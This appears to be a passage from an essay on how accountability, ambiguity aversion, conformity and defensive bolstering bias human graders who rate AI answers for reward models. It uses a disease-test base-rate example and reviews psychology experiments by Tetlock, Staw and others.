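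This feeling would be mistaken. You can work out your chance of winning the bet from the 50 red balls, but the 90% in Answer A is a claim about a patient and doesn't measure the chance that Answer A is right. This grader doesn't know the odds that either answer is right. A better match for the known urn would be an answer from a model that got 50 of 100 similar questions right, compared with an answer from an untested model.

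Fear of blame could still affect the grader's choice. A grader who wrongly chose Answer A could say, "It gave a definite figure and showed its steps." If the grader wrongly chose the hedged answer, the reviewer could point out that it included a warning that its figure might not apply. The grader may therefore choose Answer A because that mistake would be easier to explain, without believing it is more likely to be correct.

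The amounts people pay to avoid ambiguity suggest that ambiguity aversion would mostly affect close decisions. Suppose a grader thinks the hedged answer has a 55% chance of being right and the confident one a 45% chance. A 20% discount lowers the hedged answer to 44%, so the confident one narrowly wins. A grader who has done the arithmetic might start with 90% for the hedged answer and 10% for the confident one. The same discount leaves the hedged answer at 72%. Applying percentages from bets on urns to opinions about answers is speculative, but even a discount twice as large wouldn't reverse the second grader's choice.

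Knowledge of the subject might remove the discount. In an experiment by Heath and Tversky that Camerer and Weber describe, people who knew a lot about football preferred betting on football to betting on a chance device with the same probability of winning, while people who knew little preferred the chance device. Similarly, graders who understand base rates may be comfortable backing a hedged answer about them.

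The kind of hedge may matter too. *Attributions for ambiguity in a treatment-decision context can create ambiguity aversion* (Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues, 2022) reports that what people see as the reason for ambiguity in a treatment decision can lead them to avoid it or seek it. A grader might react quite differently to "It would be higher for someone with symptoms", which gives a reason that sounds like expertise, than to "I may be wrong about this", which doesn't.

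A grader can mark down hedged answers without being biased. If a model hedges in 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, a hedge lowers an even chance that an answer is right to one in three. To test for ambiguity aversion, researchers could tell graders that hedged and unhedged answers are right equally often, then tell half of the graders that a reviewer will see which of their verdicts were wrong. If that half favored unhedged answers more than the other half did, the difference would be hard to explain by what hedges indicate about accuracy.

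The DVD experiment also suggests that the reviewer's own knowledge matters. A reviewer often needs an answer key to see that a grader has failed, much as the experimenter needed a student's written film preference to see that the student had failed. Checking verdicts against a key gives graders a reason to get the answer right, but it may also make those who have to guess more likely to choose the guess that would look better if wrong. If that guess is usually the unhedged answer, the reward model will learn to mark down even accurate qualifications.

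### When "unsure" is the safe choice

Ambiguity aversion may have the opposite effect when a grader sees only Answer A and has to accept it, reject it or mark it "unsure." Accepting or rejecting it is like betting on red or black from the unknown urn, because the grader doesn't know the chance of being right either way. If the chance that Answer A is right could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so could the chance that it is wrong.

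Suppose a grader earns 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "unsure." The table compares a grader who uses the middle of the range with one who assumes the worst case for each verdict. Assuming the worst case is an extreme version of the caution Ellsberg described.

| Verdict | Expected points, middle of the range | Expected points, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 0.5 | 0.3 |
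| Reject | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unsure | 0.4 | 0.4 |

One grader guesses, and the other chooses "unsure." Ambiguity aversion therefore gives no reason to prefer rejecting an answer to accepting it. A grader who rejects every answer they can't check is more likely to be responding to a reviewer who punishes false acceptances more than false rejections.

Choosing "unsure" can prevent many mistakes. If a grader guesses at random on 100 answers, half of them wrong, the grader will accept about 25 wrong answers and reject about 25 correct ones. A grader who marks all 100 "unsure" makes neither kind of mistake, although someone else then has to check the answers.

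Curley, Eraker and Yates (1984), in *An investigation of patients' reactions to therapeutic uncertainty*, gave 306 outpatients and spouses a questionnaire about a hypothetical treatment for leg pain. When the chance of success was ambiguous, 21.0% would avoid a treatment they had accepted when the same chance was known, and 33.7% preferred to leave the decision to the physician. Many patients would leave it to the physician even with known odds, so the second figure doesn't measure ambiguity aversion, but it does suggest that handing over a hard decision is attractive when someone better informed is available.

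The grading form and the reviewer determine whether graders can do the same. If graders must pick the better of two answers, the unhedged one may again look safer. Adding an "unsure" option won't help much if the reviewer treats it as a sign of incompetence, because a guess that might be right then looks better than admitting they don't know.

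## Conformity to an audience whose views are known

A grader who can't tell whether an answer is right may still know which verdict the reviewer would like. Giving that verdict takes less work than checking the answer, and it is safer than saying "unsure" to a reviewer who dislikes hearing it.

In the essay *The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*, Tetlock (1985) compares people who make decisions to politicians. He assumes that they want the approval and respect of those to whom they are accountable, and that, other things being equal, they prefer to get it with little effort. His theory, the social contingency model, predicts three responses to accountability:

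| Situation | Predicted response |
| --- | --- |
| The person knows the audience's view and hasn't taken a position | Adopt the audience's view |
| The person doesn't know the audience's view and hasn't taken a position | Preemptive self-criticism |
| The person has already taken a position | Defensive bolstering |

Tetlock uses the term "acceptability heuristic" for adopting the audience's view, which spares people the work of weighing the arguments. According to *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), no other theory has influenced accountability research as much.

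Someone who doesn't know the audience's view can also combine these responses by guessing the view and still preparing for objections. Simonson's students may have done this if they assumed their classmates respected quality.

### Liberal, conservative and unknown audiences

*Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy* (Fredholm, 1998) describes a 1983 experiment in which Tetlock compared known and unknown audiences. Participants reported their thoughts on three controversial issues and rated their attitudes. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their views face to face to someone with liberal, conservative or unknown views. People who knew the other person's politics moved their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking was no more complex than usual. Those who didn't know the other person's views thought in more complex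 ways and didn't shift their positions.

Fredholm calls adopting the other person's view the "lazy" option. But people might also conform because they think hard about how a conservative would argue and find some of the arguments convincing. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes a larger experiment that could separate these explanations.

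The 325 participants considered affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Participants in a quarter of the groups were unaccountable. They learned that their answers were anonymous and that researchers at another institution would analyze them. The other participants expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some knew nothing about this partner, and some learned that the partner held consistently liberal views, supporting affirmative action and the freeze and opposing capital punishment and tuition. Others learned that the partner took the opposite position on all four.

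In each of these four audience conditions, half of the participants wrote down their thoughts for five minutes before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. This made eight groups of about 40 people each. All the accountable participants knew about the discussion before they did either task, so their accountability was predecisional.

Participants rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good). In the table, higher averages mean more liberal attitudes.

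| Audience | Thoughts first | Ratings first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants who wrote their thoughts before rating the policies shifted 0.69 points toward a liberal partner's views and 0.43 points toward a conservative partner's, compared with participants who had no audience. Both shifts were statistically significant. When participants rated the policies first, both differences were less than 0.1 points, and the audience had no significant effect.

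If conformity were automatic, it should have appeared in both columns. Tetlock and colleagues had expected that it might, and were surprised that it didn't. They concluded that participants shifted because they tried to understand the partner's politics and built that perspective into their own view. Giving graders more time may therefore not prevent conformity. A grader who knows that the reviewer likes visible steps could spend the extra time looking for merits in Answer A's steps.

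Participants probably shifted less toward the conservative partner because of their own politics. They wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so agreeing with a conservative meant going further against their own opinions and those of the people around them.

People thought more when they didn't know their audience's views. Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, integrative complexity averaged 2.05 for a partner with unknown views, compared with 1.56 for no audience, 1.66 for a liberal and 1.76 for a conservative. The average position of people with an unknown audience also moved little toward the middle of the scale, since 4.68 is only slightly closer to the midpoint of 4 than 4.80 is. However, liberals and conservatives could both have become more moderate without changing the average much.

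### Did participants change their minds or only their answers?

Tetlock and colleagues promised participants that their written thoughts would remain confidential, but the partner would see their ratings. If participants were only telling the partner what the partner wanted to hear, their written thoughts shouldn't have changed.

But the notes did change with the expected audience. Participants who expected a liberal wrote an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, while those who expected a conservative wrote 1.49 liberal thoughts and 0.93 conservative ones. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the number of thoughts of each kind, the audience's effect on the ratings shrank but remained significant. The simplest interpretation is that participants partly changed how they thought about the issues and partly adjusted what they said.

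I would put only moderate weight on that split.

Someone preparing to meet a conservative may collect conservative arguments without believing them. Counting thoughts is also a crude measure of thinking, because a decisive argument counts the same as a passing remark. Some effect could therefore remain after adjusting for these counts, even if the whole shift came from a real change of mind. Tetlock and colleagues measured attitudes only once, while participants still expected the discussion. A better test would have been to cancel the discussion and then have participants rate their attitudes again in private.

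The right fix depends on whether graders are hiding their judgments or have formed different ones. If they privately believe that Answer B is right and mark A to please the reviewer, collecting their verdicts anonymously should reveal what they actually think. If knowing the reviewer's taste has already changed which features they notice, anonymity comes too late, and the reviewer should instead avoid revealing any preference before grading begins.

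The experiment also had no comparison group that learned about another person's politics without having to answer to that person. Hearing about someone's views could therefore be enough to cause part of the shift.

### Ratings of other people's work

Performance ratings are closer to grading than attitudes to capital punishment are, because the rater compares someone's work with a standard. Raters often know what the person they are rating thinks of that work, and may have to explain a low rating to them in person. Fredholm describes a 1987 study by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia in which many executives said they inflated ratings to avoid confrontations. They considered this good management rather than error.

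Klimoski and Inks (1990), in *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, found that raters who had seen a worker's high self-rating gave higher ratings, according to Shore, Tashchian and Forrester (2015), in *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance*. Shore and colleagues add that self-ratings have this effect even when raters don't expect to give the worker feedback, so accountability can't be the whole explanation.

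*Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) separates the effect of knowing the audience's view from the effect of being accountable to that audience, which the experiment on political attitudes could not do. Business students played a supervisor and rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work. When the work was moderately poor, students rated it more leniently if they had seen the subordinate's self-rating or expected to give feedback, and those who did both gave the highest ratings. When the work was very good, neither had a significant effect. The leniency therefore favored the weaker work, a pattern that would produce false acceptances in grading.

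Objective information can limit this drift. In *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), 261 undergraduates did a similar task, and self-ratings again influenced their ratings of poor work but not of good work. Objective information about how people normally perform had more influence than the self-ratings. A grader who knows how often models fail on the 90% trap might likewise be less influenced by a confident-sounding answer.

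Shore and colleagues tested whether peers' opinions have a similar effect. They gave 120 business students an answer key to score a fictitious worker's 40 catalog lookups and price calculations. The worker had made either 12 errors or 5. After counting the errors, the students saw ratings from one or three of the worker's peers, then gave their own rating from 1 to 9.

| Work | Peers gave low ratings | Peers gave high ratings |
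| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor (12 errors) | 3.47 | 5.00 |
| Good (5 errors) | 4.64 | 6.80 |

The students gave poor work that peers had praised a higher average rating (5.00) than good work that peers had criticized (4.64), even though the students had just counted the errors themselves. One peer's opinion had about as much influence as the opinions of three.

The students weren't necessarily being irrational. The peers gave reasons, such as that the worker had done well on a difficult task, and a student who didn't know how hard the task was could learn something from that. The students also had to judge how good 12 errors in 40 is, which is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether 90% is the right answer to the disease-test question. Shore and colleagues didn't vary accountability, so their experiment measures the effect of a known opinion but not how much accountability adds to it.

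Conformity differs from leniency because it can also lower ratings. Students who expected to give a worker feedback rated poor work more leniently, but good work received lower ratings when peers had criticized it than when peers had praised it. Accountable raters might likewise become harsher when they know that a supervisor holds a critical opinion.

### Methods that an audience approves of

An audience can prefer a method of judging without preferring a particular verdict. In the advertising experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing*, agency staff privately judged 12 ads, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Nobody told them which ads their superiors liked. But supervisors in the research and account departments tend to favor numbers, and those in the creative department empathy and personal judgment.

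Accountability made staff from different departments of the same agency less likely to agree, although they looked at the same ads and data. When they had to answer for their predictions, research and account staff gave the data more weight, and creative staff gave it less.

The staff chose their own careers, so the experiment can't show that they were conforming. Creative staff may trust their instincts more, and having to justify a prediction could make anyone rely more on what they already trust. Either way, a company that employs doctors and professional writers as graders could see a similar split. Under review, the doctors might focus more on the arithmetic and the writers more on the prose. The writers would then have a respectable reason to prefer Answer A.

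People can also learn what an audience approves of from written rules. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied a task in which people use several imperfect cues to predict an outcome. Process accountability encouraged people to conform too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability encouraged them to deviate too far.

Both are mistakes. Suppose a rubric has a rule that graders should prefer the answer that shows its steps, and that answer is the right one in 80 of 100 pairs.

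| How the grader uses the rule | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Follows it every time | 80 |
| Overrides it in 20 pairs, on hunches no better than chance | 68 |
| Overrides it in 10 pairs, after finding that the rule picks the wrong answer | 90 |

Overriding the rule on a hunch lowers a grader's score because the rule would have been right in 16 of the 20 pairs where the grader overrode it. A company that sees graders scoring 68 might reasonably order them to follow the rubric. It would gain 12 correct verdicts from each grader who had been guessing, but lose 10 from each grader who had been checking the arithmetic, including the verdict for Answer B.

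Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that process accountability produced less excessive conformity when group norms focused people on themselves, and that outcome accountability produced less excessive deviation when norms focused them on others. They also concluded that the advantage of process accountability depends on how good the prescribed rules are and how much of the outcome is unpredictable. In the disease test, the arithmetic determines the correct answer, so a grader who has done it has no reason to defer to a rule about layout.

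### How graders learn which verdict to give

A supervisor can reveal a preference without meaning to, for example by praising a grader's comment about "clear structure" in a team meeting. The 1989 experiment suggests that the other graders would then mention structure more often in their explanations, and probably also think about it more while reading.

A rubric is more explicit and reaches every grader. If it gives three points for layout and explanation and two for a correct conclusion, Answer A can beat the correct Answer B by three points to two. A grader who reports that result has followed instructions and need not have misjudged the arithmetic. Conformity then leads every grader to the same wrong verdict, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help.

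Companies can also check graders by how often they agree with one another, which makes the majority the audience. Nobody announces the majority's view in advance, but a grader can often predict it. Suppose that 60 of 100 graders honestly believe Answer A is right and 40 know that it is Answer B. A vote for A would match a randomly chosen colleague about 60% of the time, and the majority of nine colleagues about 73% of the time. The 40 who know better also know that the 90% trap catches most people. If half of them vote for A to protect their agreement scores, the figures change as follows:

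| | Honest verdicts | After 20 graders switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for A | 60 | 80 |
| Votes for B | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that two random graders agree | 52% | 68% |
| Correct verdicts | 40% | 20% |

Agreement rises while accuracy halves, so a company that looked only at agreement would think its graders had improved. The reward model would also learn the wrong preference more strongly. Under the usual conversion from votes to scores, Answer A's lead over Answer B would grow from ln(60/40), about 0.41, to ln(80/20), about 1.39.

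On questions that most graders get right, the same pressure pushes the remaining graders toward the right answer. Agreement checks could therefore improve a dataset overall while making it worse on questions with tempting wrong answers. These numbers are illustrative. The closest experimental evidence comes from Shore and colleagues, whose raters saw their peers' opinions instead of having to predict them.

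A machine's verdict can also become the expected one when graders see it first. The model isn't an audience, since graders don't have to explain themselves to it, but a reviewer who asks for an explanation only when they overrule the model makes it easier to agree. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a "Rubber-Stamp Effect," in which people short of time believe the machine instead of checking it. If developers then use the approved verdicts to train or calibrate an automated judge, the errors compound.

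### An audience that wants the right answer

Conformity pushes a grader toward whatever the reviewer is known to favor, which isn't always the more polished answer. If the reviewer is known for asking "did you count the healthy people who test positive?", the easiest way to please them is to count those people, and the count leads to Answer B. A grader who only wants approval will then reach the same verdict as one who cares about the truth.

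Incentives for accuracy can have a similar effect. Fredholm describes a 1993 experiment by Salvemini, Reilly and Smither in which some raters learned that a worker had received good or bad ratings in a previous job. The prospect of money made the raters more accurate and reduced their bias. People's goals also seem to matter. In an experiment on business decisions, participants knew that a member of their group favored a poor solution. Most conformed, including those who didn't have to explain their decision to that person. The exceptions were accountable participants whom the researchers had first prompted to think about accuracy instead of getting along. They decided independently and made better decisions.

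A second audience can also help. In Fredholm's experiment, students rated a teaching assistant's videotaped lecture, and all of them expected to meet the assistant. Some also expected a faculty representative to review their ratings, or to meet them and ask for an explanation. The more accountable students were to the representative, the more accurate their overall ratings were. The representative gave them a reason not to simply please the assistant.

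But people accountable to two audiences with opposing views may avoid the decision. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green and colleagues (2000) examined tactics such as passing the decision to someone else, delaying it or leaving the situation, as well as the more effortful search for a compromise. A grader who answers to a supervisor who likes detail and an expert who likes brevity might skip the pair of answers.

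Wanting correct verdicts is also different from having an opinion about which verdict is correct. A reviewer who values accuracy but believes the answer is 90% will push graders toward Answer A. Graders who can't do the arithmetic can please even a well-informed reviewer only by guessing what that reviewer believes. Reviewers who aren't certain of an answer would therefore do better not to share their opinion. In a 1985 essay, Tetlock recommends studying a similar arrangement for governments, Alexander George's "multiple advocacy," in which advisers from different parts of an organization hold a balanced debate. One crucial feature is that the advisers don't know what the leaders think.

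### Writing the criteria before seeing the machine's judgment

Dietz proposes a way to keep a machine's opinion from becoming the expected one. People first decide which single pieces of information, or "nuggets," a good answer must contain, and a language model then checks which answers contain each nugget.

In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads several systems' answers in random order, without the systems' names. The expert highlights important passages or writes notes, and marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or avoid. The language model then rewords the notes as clear questions, but it can't add criteria of its own. Before settling on a criterion, the expert can see which passages the model would match to it and revise the wording if it matches too many or too few. The model then applies the finished list to every answer, and the expert inspects the resulting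 ranking.

For the disease test, a competent expert might list "concludes that the chance is about 9%" as a must-have and "gives the detection rate as the final answer" as an error to avoid. Answer A would fail on both points, however well it is laid out. The expert would have set these criteria without knowing whether a machine preferred A.

The method depends heavily on what the expert writes. Answer B's two plain sentences might fail even a sensible-sounding must-have such as "Explains how false positives affect the result." An expert who falls for the 90% trap could write "uses the test's detection rate" as a must-have, and the model would reward that mistake in every answer it checked. Experts who read the answers first may also take their criteria from a polished one. After reading Answer A, for example, they may conclude that a good answer defines its terms.

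Dietz describes the tool but does not test whether people who use it accept fewer wrong answers. An experiment could give three groups the same pairs of answers. One group would see a machine's verdict first, another would write criteria first, and the third would do the arithmetic before reading either answer. The third group's results would show how much of the benefit comes from hiding the machine's opinion and how much from working out the answer independently.

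## Defensive bolstering of a judgment already made

A grader who has already marked Answer A correct has a verdict to defend, unlike one who works out the answer before reading anyone else's. When someone asks this grader for reasons, a good objection to Answer A would prove their own verdict wrong. Tetlock's model predicts that people in this position mostly look for reasons why they were right, which is called defensive bolstering.

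Tetlock, talking to Beck, traced this response to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. A grader might believe both "I check answers carefully" and "I accepted an answer that was wrong by 81 percentage points." Finding a defense for the answer removes the clash, even in private. An audience adds a second motive. According to a teaching handout from Central European University (CEU), people want to seem competent to themselves, to protect their self-esteem, and to others, to protect their reputation.

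### Rating a policy before thinking about it

Tetlock and colleagues tested the prediction in their experiment on capital punishment and three other policies. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half afterwards. The table gives the integrative complexity and one-sidedness of what they wrote. One-sidedness is the share of a person's thoughts on an issue that belong to the more common side, liberal or conservative, so a score of 1 means every thought supports the same side.

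| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | One-sidedness, thoughts first | One-sidedness, ratings first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Accountability to an audience whose views participants didn't know raised complexity by 0.49 points when participants wrote their thoughts first and lowered it by 0.25 points when they rated the policies first. Without an audience, the order made almost no difference. The interaction between timing and accountability was significant for the two scores taken together (F = 7.08, p < 0.001).

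Among participants who rated first, expecting a liberal partner lowered complexity by 0.32 points and expecting a conservative one lowered it by 0.17, though the 0.17 difference would not be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test. The evidence on one-sidedness is weaker. All three accountable groups that rated first were more one-sided than the unaccountable group, but only the difference for a liberal partner was significant, and only barely.

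Tetlock and colleagues concluded that committing to a position in private isn't enough to simplify people's thinking. The complexity scores fit that conclusion, but stating an opinion seems to have led people to write more thoughts in its favor, even when nobody would ask them about it. Most participants held liberal views, and unaccountable participants wrote an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already rated the policies, compared with 1.75 if they hadn't.

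The accountable participants knew about the discussion from the start, but they still became defensive if they had to take a position before they had time to think. A company could cause the same defensiveness by telling graders about the review in advance but giving them a form that puts the verdict before the comments.

Most of these students probably had opinions about capital punishment before they arrived, yet those who wrote their thoughts first for an unknown audience were the most self-critical. A private leaning toward Answer A may therefore be much easier to reconsider than a recorded verdict.

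Accountability may affect people more if they worry about what others think, whether it makes their thinking more complex or more defensive. Greater social anxiety went with more complex thoughts among participants who wrote first for an unknown audience, and with simpler, more one-sided thoughts among those who rated first and expected a conservative audience. This evidence is weak, because each correlation comes from about 40 people and most of the study's other predictions about personality failed.

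A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured what people wrote while preparing for a discussion. Nobody showed them a mistake and gave them a chance to correct it. Experiments on failing investments come closer to that situation.

### Managers who keep funding a failure

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a choice despite growing evidence that it is failing. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, business students played administrators and decided how much money to give a policy that was going badly. The researchers varied how secure the job was and how much resistance the policy met. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the students were most likely to increase the funding when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board of directors.

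A skeptical board can give an administrator a reason to continue a wasteful policy, because stopping would confirm the board's doubts, while continuing leaves a chance of being proved right.

A grader who begins to suspect that Answer A is wrong may face a similar choice. Suppose that admitting the mistake costs the grader 1 unit of standing, and that getting caught after defending it costs 2. If the reviewer has a chance q of missing the error, the expected cost of defending the verdict is

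2 × (1 − q).

This is less than 1 whenever q is above 50%, so the grader has a reason to defend Answer A if the reviewer will probably miss the error, which is more likely when the answer is polished. If the reviewer has an answer key, q is zero, and admitting the mistake is better for the grader.

This grader is bluffing, whereas someone who bolsters may come to believe the defense, but both record the same wrong verdict.

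Some evidence suggests that backing down damages a person's reputation. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, had 429 people read about a CEO who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Those who read that the CEO finished the product anyway rated the CEO's integrity at 4.10 on average, compared with 3.77 among those who read that the CEO cut the company's losses. Ability ratings were closer (4.13 and 3.97). In a second experiment, 602 people could entrust part of a bonus to someone who had supposedly made one of these choices. They sent 60% of the bonus to a person who had persisted and 47% to a person who had stopped.

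However, the prospect of such rewards did not make people more likely to persist. In a third experiment with 1,589 people, those who knew that another player would see their choice were about as likely to escalate as those who chose in private (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have internalized how others would judge them. It is also possible that reputation has little to do with escalation, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Because nobody had to justify a choice, it also tested the effect of being watched more than the effect of being accountable.

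The CEO's decision also had no clearly correct answer, so observers judged character more than accuracy. A grader who changes a verdict from 90% to 9% after doing the arithmetic might look unreliable to one reviewer and competent to another.

### How often do people escalate?

The best-known experiment on escalation is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), in which 240 undergraduates made investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, and others learned that another financial officer had made that choice. After seeing how the divisions performed, each student split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the most to the division that had received the first investment when they had chosen it themselves and then learned that it had done badly.

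*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with 400 people and the same materials. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that they allocated to the division that had received the first investment.

| Result of the first investment | Participant had chosen the division | Another officer had chosen it |
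| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

As in the original 1976 study, people gave more money to divisions they had chosen themselves. But unlike in that study, bad results reduced their commitment. Those who had chosen a failing division were reluctant to abandon it completely, but on average they gave it less than half of the new money.

Self-justification doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Making the first choice added $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones, when there was nothing to justify. The difference between these increases could be chance, but the theory predicts a larger increase after bad results.

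A simpler explanation is that people who chose a division liked it better from the start. Some of the others inherited a division they wouldn't have picked. The same problem affects grading. A grader who marked Answer A correct presumably found it convincing, and may stick to that verdict because it still seems right rather than to save face.

Other replications give little support to the original finding. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who instead invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this failed replication and one mixed result.

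A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues is more favorable. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. But it concluded that researchers had neglected social causes, including reputation, which matter most for accountability. Most experiments in this field also use hypothetical decisions. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost none have tested personal responsibility and self-justification with real consequences.

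An experiment could distinguish graders' defense of a verdict from honest belief in it. Researchers would select only graders who had accepted Answer A and show all of them the count of 1,000 people. Half would see it immediately, and half only after writing a signed justification for a reviewer. Since both groups would have started with the same mistaken belief, writing the justification would be the likely reason if fewer people in the second group changed their verdicts.

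### Can process accountability undo the damage?

In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared six ways of getting people to abandon a losing course of action. Two were accountability for process and accountability for outcome. The others were making decisions more thoroughly, setting a minimum goal in advance, making failure less threatening, and weakening the link between a bad result and the decision maker's ability.

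Simonson and Staw found that process accountability reduced escalation, whereas outcome accountability tended to increase it. This makes sense if people escalate to justify themselves. People who have to answer for a bad result can escape blame only if the result improves, so they have a reason to keep trying, while people who have to answer for their procedure can defend stopping by showing that they followed the evidence when it changed. Simonson and Staw proposed that process accountability makes people more vigilant, but they did not measure what people were thinking.

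FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication of this result, published by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. The second had more participants and put them under stronger accountability. Neither type of accountability had an effect in either experiment. This weakens Patil and colleagues' claim that one advantage of process accountability is that it makes people less inclined to keep putting resources into a failing project.

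Process accountability might still help when decisions extend over a longer period. In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek had students play a manager mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, the students could read messages about the trainee, most of them unfavorable, before deciding whether to keep, transfer or dismiss him. Some students expected to explain the quality of their decision process to an expert committee.

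Process accountability made students more willing to give up on Mayer, the trainee, mainly at the later stages. Moser and colleagues argue that people who must explain their procedure first want enough information to justify quitting, but they have to keep the trainee while they collect it, which increases their commitment. Accountability therefore did less over time to keep the search for information unbiased, even though its effect on the decision to quit grew.

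The experiment had only 76 usable participants in three groups. The accountable students also read that they should "carefully gather information and deliberate on the arguments," so the instruction may have helped regardless of the committee. Another experiment with repeated decisions, *Choice, Accountability, and Effortful Processing in Escalation Situations*, suggests the opposite effect, since people who had made the original choice and were accountable for it escalated at later stages.

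Given these results, a company shouldn't rely on a question about procedure to make graders withdraw a mistaken verdict. Nobody in these experiments graded AI answers, but graders could do something similar to setting a minimum goal in advance. Before reading Answer A, a grader could write, "I will reject any answer that doesn't match my count of 1,000 people." The grader could then reject Answer A by following the rule, without having to admit a mistake.

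### Answer A with the verdict first, and with the reasons first

In the first sequence, a grader reads Answer A, finds it clear and marks it correct. The form then requires a written justification, which a reviewer will read. The grader writes that the answer defines the detection rate, uses the figure given in the problem and explains each step. These statements are all true, but none of them shows that the conclusion is right. Bolstering begins when the grader's task changes from finding out whether 90% is correct to showing that accepting it was reasonable.

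The reviewer then asks why Answer A never uses the 9% false alarm rate. Someone who hadn't taken a position might treat the question as a clue. The committed grader replies, "That figure applies to healthy people, and this person tested positive." This assumes that a person who tests positive can't be healthy, which is the mistake in Answer A. A reviewer who isn't sure of the arithmetic may accept the reply because it sounds sensible, and the grader now has a second statement to defend.

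In the second sequence, the grader knows about the review from the beginning and must list reasons for and against Answer A before giving a verdict. The reasons for it are the same as before. While looking for a reason against it, the grader notices that Answer A lists the 9% figure but never uses it. The grader then uses it to count the healthy people who test positive, gets about 89, and compares them with the 9 ill people. The grader fails Answer A and has no earlier verdict to retract.

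Listing reasons before judging removes a motive to overlook errors, but it doesn't give graders the skill to find them. A grader who can't think of a real objection might write "a bit long" under the reasons against and accept the answer. A grader who has already silently decided that Answer A is right could also treat the list as a formality.

Bolstering also protects false rejections. Suppose another grader sees only Answer B, thinks 9% is absurdly low for a test that catches 90% of cases, and rejects the answer. When asked to justify this, the grader can say that two sentences aren't enough to explain a medical probability. If the reviewer then produces the correct calculation, the grader can insist that Answer B should have included it, which may be a fair complaint but doesn't make the answer wrong.

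Defensiveness also protects correct verdicts. A grader who has accepted Answer B and written down why will be harder to talk out of it, even if the reviewer believes the 90% figure. This is an advantage when the first verdict is right and the reviewer is wrong, which is when conformity does the most harm.

An early mistake can also affect how a grader judges later answers. A grader who has defended Answer A may later get a question about how many travelers flagged by an airport scanner are carrying weapons. That question requires the same reasoning, so accepting a correct answer to it would expose the earlier mistake. This resembles the investment experiments more than a single verdict does, because the grader has to decide whether to commit further to a failing position.

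In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one too early. A grader corrected for wrongly accepting an answer might likewise behave differently from one corrected for wrongly rejecting an answer.

### What polish has to do with it

Bolstering has no built-in preference for polished answers. It preserves whatever verdict came first, so it favors polish only if polish influenced that verdict.

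In a made-up example, a grader judges 100 answers, 25 of each kind in the table, and the polished ones make a better first impression. The grader's first verdict is wrong on 40 answers. The grader would correct half of these mistakes by reconsidering them with an open mind, but only a quarter while defending them. For simplicity, the example assumes that the grader never changes a correct verdict.

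| Kind of answer | Mistaken first verdicts | Left after open reconsideration | Left after defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polished and wrong | 16 accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Plain and wrong | 4 accepted | 2 | 3 |
| Polished and right | 4 rejected | 2 | 3 |
| Plain and right | 16 rejected | 8 | 12 |

The grader initially accepts 37 of the 50 polished answers and 13 of the 50 plain ones, although half of each group is right. If it reconsiders its judgments with an open mind, it accepts 31 polished answers and 19 plain ones. If it defends its judgments instead, it accepts 34 and 16, so more of its original preference for polish reaches the reward model.

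If polish did not influence first impressions, there would be 10 of the same 40 mistakes in each row. Defending the first judgment would still leave more mistakes than reconsidering it openly, 30 instead of 20, but the grader would accept polished and plain answers equally often.

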